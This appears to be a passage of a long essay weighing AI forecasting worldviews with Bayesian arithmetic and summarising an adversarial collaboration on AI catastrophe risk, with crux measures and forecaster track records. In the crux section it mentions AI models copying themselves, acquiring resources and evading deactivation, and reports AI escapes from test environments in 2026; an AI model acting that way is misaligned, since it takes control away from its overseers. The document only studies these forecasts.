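The last reading comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Suppose the chance of a figure of at least 40 percent is 0.1 if capabilities stall, 0.2 if progress is steady and 0.6 if it is rapid. With the weights from the first table, the overall chance is 0.40 under *AI 2027* and 0.20 under normal technology.

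| Reading | *AI 2027* | Normal technology | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of at least $100 billion by July | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Measured uplift below 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Remote Labor Index above 35% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| At least 40% of OpenAI's tasks, ignoring the Index | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| At least 40% of OpenAI's tasks, given the Index result | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the first four ratios gives a Bayes factor of 6, which would move someone from even odds to 86 percent for *AI 2027*. But this counts some evidence twice. The Index and OpenAI's figure both measure how capable agents have become, so anyone who has seen one should be less surprised by the other.

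The chain rule shows by how much. Under normal technology, the Index result cuts the weight on a stall to zero and leaves steady and rapid progress at 50 percent each. OpenAI's figure then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.40, twice what it was before. Under *AI 2027*, the weight on rapid progress rises from 55 to about 92 percent, and the probability of OpenAI's figure from 0.40 to 0.57. Using the last row instead of the fourth, the Bayes factor is

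2 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.42 ≈ 4.25

and the probability of *AI 2027* is 81 percent.

The correction is small for two readings but grows quickly with more. If ten more benchmarks came in, each of which would have a ratio of 2 if it were the only evidence, naive multiplication would shift the odds by a further factor of 1,024. But all the capability evidence together can never shift them by more than 0.55 / 0.10, or 5.5, which is the ratio of the two worldviews' weights on rapid progress. Once everyone is sure that progress is rapid, another impressive benchmark doesn't favour either worldview.

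### Whose likelihoods?

The prior odds matter, as usual. Someone who started at 10 percent for *AI 2027* would end at 32 percent instead of 81. It is more troubling that the result depends so much on the probabilities within each worldview, such as the 10 percent chance of rapid progress under normal technology.

A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that figure and could cite *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, according to which the framework predicts slow timelines because impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". On this reading, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in the framework. Normal technology could then give rapid progress the same 55 percent probability as *AI 2027* does, and the capability evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

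A critic could reply that, according to *Lab vs. Life*, the original essay claims that current abilities are overblown and that each advance has to wait for the previous one to spread. Someone who read the essay that way in 2025 might have given rapid progress a probability of only 5 percent. The critic could add that METR itself thought its uplift figures were too low.

| Likelihoods from | Revenue | Uplift | Both capability readings | Bayes factor | *AI 2027*, from even odds |
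|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 81% |
| A defender of normal technology | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| A critic of normal technology | 3 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 16 | 94% |

The same four readings can therefore count as anything from mild evidence for normal technology to strong evidence against it. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the worldview predicted, not what happened. Only people who held the worldview could have settled that, by writing down their probabilities in April 2025.

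Disagreement about likelihoods also explains why each side in the debate over how fast people are adopting AI seems to get more certain as evidence comes in, a pattern Narayanan and Kapoor noticed. People who agree on the likelihoods must move in the same direction when they see the same evidence, even if they start far apart, so two sides that move apart must disagree about which view makes the evidence more likely. In this debate, they often count different things. One side points to the 100 million people who tried ChatGPT within about two months. The other points out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

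### Likelihoods written afterwards

Both worldviews predate the four readings, but the likelihoods in the example were chosen afterwards. Someone who knows that the Index reached 41.3 percent will find it hard to remember how unlikely that seemed when it stood at 2.5 percent. The readings were also chosen in hindsight, and other evidence could be added. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that the journalist Derek Thompson found the economy consistent with normal technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These facts should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the *AI 2027* team also expected a normal economy until shortly before strong AGI.

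A worldview that someone invents after seeing the readings is a worse problem. It can give all four readings a probability of 1, which is 78 times the 0.0128 from *AI 2027*. The remedy is to count how many such worldviews there could have been. If each reading could have fallen into any of five bands, there were 625 possible combinations, and someone could have tailored a worldview to each. Nobody had reason to favour one in advance, so each should get only 1/625 of the group's prior probability. If the group as a whole has the same prior probability as *AI 2027*, the tailored worldview that fits the readings ends up only an eighth as probable as *AI 2027*.

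A less extreme revision, such as Narayanan's exception for self-improvement, also produces a new model, which deserves little credit for fitting what was already known by July 2026.

### Worldviews missing from the list

The 81 percent is a share of the probability that the two worldviews hold between them, so it means little if neither is right. Others exist. The legal-research site beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) excerpts an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who also reject talk of AGI as an alchemy that will dissolve human institutions, but treat AI as a social technology. Even among people who study AI research there are more than two positions. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and describe four models of what happens as AI does more of the work:

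- **Explosion.** AI multiplies researchers' productivity by 1.2, then by 10, then by 100 and 1,000, and breaks through bottlenecks as it goes.
- **Fizzle.** AI does more and more of the research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

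*AI 2027* corresponds to the explosion, and the last two resemble normal technology. Fizzle fits neither. Suppose rapid progress so far is as likely under fizzle as under *AI 2027*, the revenue has the same probability of 0.30, and low uplift has a probability of 0.50. If all three start at one third, their probabilities after the evidence are 62 percent for fizzle, 31 percent for *AI 2027* and 7 percent for normal technology. The Bayes factor between *AI 2027* and normal technology is still 4.25, but the probability of *AI 2027* is 50 percentage points lower than it was before fizzle was included.

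Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who mix their view with *AI 2027* risk ending up with an inconsistent hodgepodge, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. That is a reason to give a compromise between the two views a low prior, but it doesn't apply to fizzle, which has its own mechanism.

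A Bayes factor also doesn't show whether both worldviews predicted badly. The joint statement predicted that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 went against that forecast more than two years early. If both camps had given such results a 10 percent chance by then, the Bayes factor would be 1 and the odds between the worldviews would not change. Only the low probability on both sides would show that the list of worldviews was missing something. It is therefore worth reporting each worldview's marginal likelihood next to that of a simple benchmark, such as extending the recent trend.

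### When every model is false

Bayes' rule assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, it still piles up probability on whichever predicts best on average, even when a combination would predict better. *Stacking* drops the assumption. David Wolpert proposed the technique in 1992, and Yuling Yao and colleagues adapted it to Bayesian forecasts in 2018. Instead of asking how probable each model is, it looks for the mixture that predicts best, choosing the weight w that makes the average of

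log(w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2)

as high as possible. Here p1 and p2 are the probabilities that the two models gave to each result *before* seeing it.

Suppose that *AI 2027* is better at forecasting capabilities and normal technology at forecasting diffusion, and that six readings in ten concern capabilities.

| | *AI 2027* | Normal technology | Stacked, 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to each capability result | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
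| Probability given to each diffusion result | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

After 100 readings, Bayes' rule favours *AI 2027* by 3^20 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, even though *AI 2027* was badly wrong about diffusion in 40 of them. Stacking gives *AI 2027* a weight of 70 percent and *AI as Normal Technology* 30 percent, and more readings at the same ratio don't change these weights.

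The 70 percent isn't the probability that *AI 2027* is true, so nobody should use it as the chance of a takeoff. Stacking also needs many forecasts made in advance, and this example has only four readings, with likelihoods invented afterwards. Anyone who can tell a capability reading from a diffusion reading can do better here than stacking by using each worldview for the subject it is good at, which gives a likelihood of 0.6 for every reading. This amounts to building a third worldview out of the two.

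### Evidence that could arrive before strong AGI

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the dispute in advance, because both sides hold assumptions that let them explain away evidence against their view. When models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a bottleneck, while people who expect fast progress see poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress see an accelerating feedback loop, while sceptics see AI finishing the tasks that were easiest to specify and check.

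A short calculation shows why the decisive evidence might come late. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. Most of the acceleration comes from the last few percent, so two people can watch the same steady rise in automation and disagree completely about the eventual speedup. OpenAI's figures don't measure f, the share of work automated, because they cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over. But the success rates are uneven, as sceptics would expect, with 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

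The two sides do disagree about whether people will keep finding new work to do in AI research. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking this inside the companies by looking at how often people review or correct the AI's work, whether companies stop hiring junior engineers, and whether researchers take on new kinds of tasks. They also arrange research skills as a ladder that starts with engineering, then goes up to running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, but how long AI takes to climb the lower ones gives some idea of when it will reach the top. The pace of algorithmic progress would show whether this automation makes AI improve faster.

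Another disagreement is whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Some participants in the workshop found it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things. Others expected it to need costly data and slow trial and error in each new field, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Researchers can test this now by measuring how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job, and whether that amount falls as models get better at AI research. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes another source of evidence, a project in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others give agents messy tasks outside any benchmark. In the first test, an agent built a simple app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. One success with a simple app is weak evidence about diffusion, but a series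 of such tests would show whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is closing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest near-term prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they give AI a 10 percent chance of clearly beating the best human teams at forecasting by some date, and *AI 2027* gives it 50 percent, a win for AI would multiply the odds in favor of *AI 2027* by five. The two sides would first have to agree on which tools the human teams may use. The original prediction allowed "simple automated tools", but Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that better AI also makes people better forecasters. If the teams can consult the AI they are competing against, it could hardly ever beat them by much.

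## An adversarial collaboration between people worried and unworried about AI

The likelihoods in the comparison of *AI 2027* with normal technology had to be invented because neither camp had published any. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, got 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to write down numbers of this kind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence should change their minds. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

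The 2023 project followed FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. Scott Alexander and others suspected that participants hadn't had time to absorb the arguments about AI because they also had a dozen other questions to think about. The 2023 project gave its participants more time and a single topic.

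### Eight weeks of argument

FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

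The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Both groups argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

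| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts. Six members of that group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one changed a forecast to correct a typing error.

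### Measuring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger disagreement. Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all with answers due by 2030. FRI asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and roughly hour-long forecasts on four.

For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Take the study's own example of Alice, who puts catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent. Her probability of catastrophe after a "no" follows from these numbers:

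(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157

So a "yes" would move her up by 8 percentage points and a "no" would move her down by 4.3. Weighted by their probabilities, the two moves cancel, as they must for anyone with consistent beliefs. What the measure captures is the size of the move she should expect in either direction:

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 points

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this, because going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than going from 15 to 18. When a forecast moves from p to q, the information gained is

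q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, Alice gains 0.0080 from a "yes" and 0.0027 from a "no", which averages 0.0045. An oracle who told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe would give her 0.217 on average. The question therefore gives her about 2 percent of what the oracle would, which was enough to put it among the best questions for the concerned group.

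A second measure is how much closer the answer would bring two people's views. One pair in the study, under the aliases Blake and Yael, is an example.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

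The question was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar one, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The study combines Blake's and Yael's probabilities of a "yes" into one of about 22 percent, which gives an expected gap of

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about a point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35 percent.

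Yael herself shouldn't expect this narrowing. Weighted by her own 31.5 percent chance of a "yes", the gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own forecast to fall on average. The gap shrinks only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's belief that a "yes" is less likely. A good crux therefore needs two people who disagree about how likely an event is but agree about what it would imply. In an example the study gives, one person gives both catastrophe and explosive economic growth by 2030 a 1 percent chance, while another gives catastrophe 40 percent and the growth 44 percent. Both would put catastrophe at 90 percent if the growth came and below 1 percent if it didn't, so learning whether it came would remove 99 percent of their disagreement.

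### The best questions

No question the participants found came close to that. The table gives medians for some of the more informative questions and one of the least informative. The first two columns compare each question with an oracle, and the last gives the question's expected effect on the gap between the median pair of opponents.

| Question (by 2030) | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
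| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | Widens by 10.3% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 2.04% | 0% | Narrows by 2.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | Widens by 2.0% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | Narrows by 5.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | Narrows by 0.6% |
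| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | No change |
| The US government requires testing before release | 0% | 0% | No change |

These medians understate what individuals found, because different people cared about different questions. If each participant learned the answer to only their own best question, the median would be 5.3 percent of an oracle for the concerned group and 9.5 percent for the sceptics.

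The METR question would narrow the disagreement more than any other, but the two groups would still be far apart. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1 percent, and leave the median concerned participant's at 25 percent. Most of the expected narrowing comes from a "no", which would make the concerned group slightly less worried. AI systems' escapes from test environments in 2026 are relevant but don't settle the question, because a "yes" requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

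Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would completely ignore alignment researchers changing their minds, so that question widens the gap between the groups. A concerned participant who hoped for good news from those researchers and didn't get it would become more worried.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had struggled to find near-term events to bet on, but these groups did not. The median concerned participant gave an 80 percent chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and the median sceptic gave 10 percent. But neither would change their estimate of catastrophe based on the outcome. The groups divided even more cleanly on whether global economic growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2070, with probabilities of 15 to 75 percent in one group and 0.1 to 11.2 percent in the other.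 Ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of more danger, eight of less and four of neither. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the near-term questions they examined don't explain most of the dispute. That is right for each question taken singly. They didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, and if ten separate questions each removed 5 percent of the remaining gap, together they would remove 40 percent:

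1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Real answers would overlap, as the capability readings did in the Bayesian comparison, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if a combination of events alarmed people more than the events would separately.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period: extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

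| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| A bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| A bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| A bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any bad outcome by 3023 | 40% | 30% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

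The sceptics therefore expected very capable AI this century but thought that much of the danger would come later. They argued that people would still be needed for a long tail of tasks, as with self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to deploy such systems widely. They also thought killing everyone would be very hard, but this can't explain most of the gap, because when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity by 2100, the medians were still 32 percent for the worried group and 1 percent for the sceptics.

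I would put less weight than the study does on the similar totals for the next thousand years. A constant risk of 3.5 percent a century comes to about 30 percent over ten centuries, so someone can reach the sceptics' total without sharing any of the concerned group's reasons for worry. Forecasters also have no track record over such a long period.

### Worldviews, or the way the study was run?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that deeper differences lie behind the dispute. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans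 arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several steps.

One participant also observed that sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed the things that must go right for it to survive. Carlsmith's six premises and Soares's reversed version differ in the same way. If every item gets a moderate probability, multiplying them makes extinction look unlikely on the first list and survival look unlikely on the second. Part of the apparent clash of worldviews may therefore come from how each group set up the calculation, which the groups could have tested by filling in each other's lists.

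The evidence for the worldview explanation is indirect. It comes from themes in the participants' comments and from the failure of other explanations to account for the gap. The study rejects the explanation that the groups didn't understand each other, but describes its evidence against this as moderate in the summary and strong in the conclusion. Moderate seems more accurate, because when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' account of the case for concern left out the other group's point that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the omission.

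Other readers there doubted that the difference was general. The study didn't ask about subjects other than AI, and if the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI, its members may be making an unjustified exception for an idea they are attached to. Or the difference may come from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts no break can point to history. A third reader thought the groups had unequal reasons for bias, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting to a risk of 2 or 3 percent.

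Selection could explain much of the stalemate. FRI chose the sceptics for their low forecasts in a tournament where they had already spent months exchanging arguments, so anyone those arguments had persuaded was unlikely to qualify. The concerned group consisted of people recommended as good advocates of their view. The fact that these two groups hardly changed their minds is weak evidence of how open-minded people would respond to the same 80 hours. With 11 people on each side, chance also affects the ranking of questions. When the researchers randomly resampled their participants, many cruxes changed rank, although each group's top crux was fairly stable.

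Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already given, is harder to assess without a control group. One sceptic who started at 0.000001 percent saw about an even chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect to be more worried later without being more worried now, so the sceptic raised the forecast tenfold, and later raised it again. Even a hundredfold increase barely changes the group's median. Low forecasts also limit how much a sceptic can expect to update, since someone at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent.

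The questions had problems. Both groups thought it important whether AIs with different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation, but the two questions most directly about this were worthless to the median person in either group. One participant said the answer depended entirely on who judged it. A reader on the website LessWrong was also confused by how the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement defined several terms. Another question was about two events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe if this happened at 37 percent after ten minutes' thought and at 17 percent after about an hour.

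That reversal is a reason for caution about the whole method, because every crux score depends on people knowing how they would respond to news they haven't yet received. Few studies have checked whether they do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

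### Does accuracy in the short run show whom to trust?

If the two groups can't persuade each other, an outsider might trust whichever has the better record, and FRI's 2022 tournament provides a way to compare them. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI. The full analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

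The experts had been more pessimistic than the superforecasters about every threat to humanity, especially AI. The two groups were equally accurate across 38 questions, which gives an outsider no reason to prefer either group's level of concern. But those questions covered many subjects, and the groups could still differ in accuracy on one of them. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so the superforecasters were off by ten years and the experts by five.

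In a survey, the website AI Digest tested a different group on AI alone. Around the end of 2024, 421 people began forecasting the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

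| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
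| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks but poorly on revenue, where only 58 percent of their 80 percent ranges contained the answer. Their record doesn't help much in choosing a worldview. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than people who expected them later, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI's suggested explanation is that some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. The second kind of sceptic makes the same benchmark forecasts as an enthusiast, so scoring those forecasts can't separate them. The survey also had few unworried respondents, so it can't compare them with worried ones.

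Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found larger differences between groups. He reviewed 18 months of forecasts and judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, expecting in six months what took between six and 18. Most forecasters thought AI would be able to complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open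 problems. He had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Todd's results look bad for the sceptics of 2023, most of whom were superforecasters. The results count against one of the sceptics' main arguments, that technology takes longer than enthusiasts think. But the misses are correlated. Todd traces many of his own to one cause, that AI progress sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who habitually says "sooner" will do well in such a period, whether or not they understand AI. And most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

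The concerned group of 2023 didn't foresee the breakthroughs in mathematics either. Its median forecast was a 10 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics' was 20 percent. Unless the question had an unusually strict definition, the sceptics were closer to the truth. Neither group thought the answer would much affect the probability of catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 20 percent if AI solved such problems and about 24 percent if it didn't, and the sceptics' was close to 0.1 percent in both cases.

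Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance to very capable AI by 2100. They differ less about how fast AI will advance than about whether such AI would acquire dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone and how well society would respond. Benchmarks and revenue provide little evidence on these last three questions.

An outsider who is unsure which group to trust could average their final medians with equal weights, which gives a risk of about 10 percent. If the outsider gave three times as much weight to the group with the better short-term record, the average would be 5 percent if that group were the sceptics and 15 percent if it were the concerned group. The average would fall below 1 percent only if the sceptics got about 22 times as much weight as the concerned group. The result also depends on the type of average, as it did for the forum poster's 17.42 percent. Averaging the logarithms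 of the odds with equal weights gives 1.7 percent.
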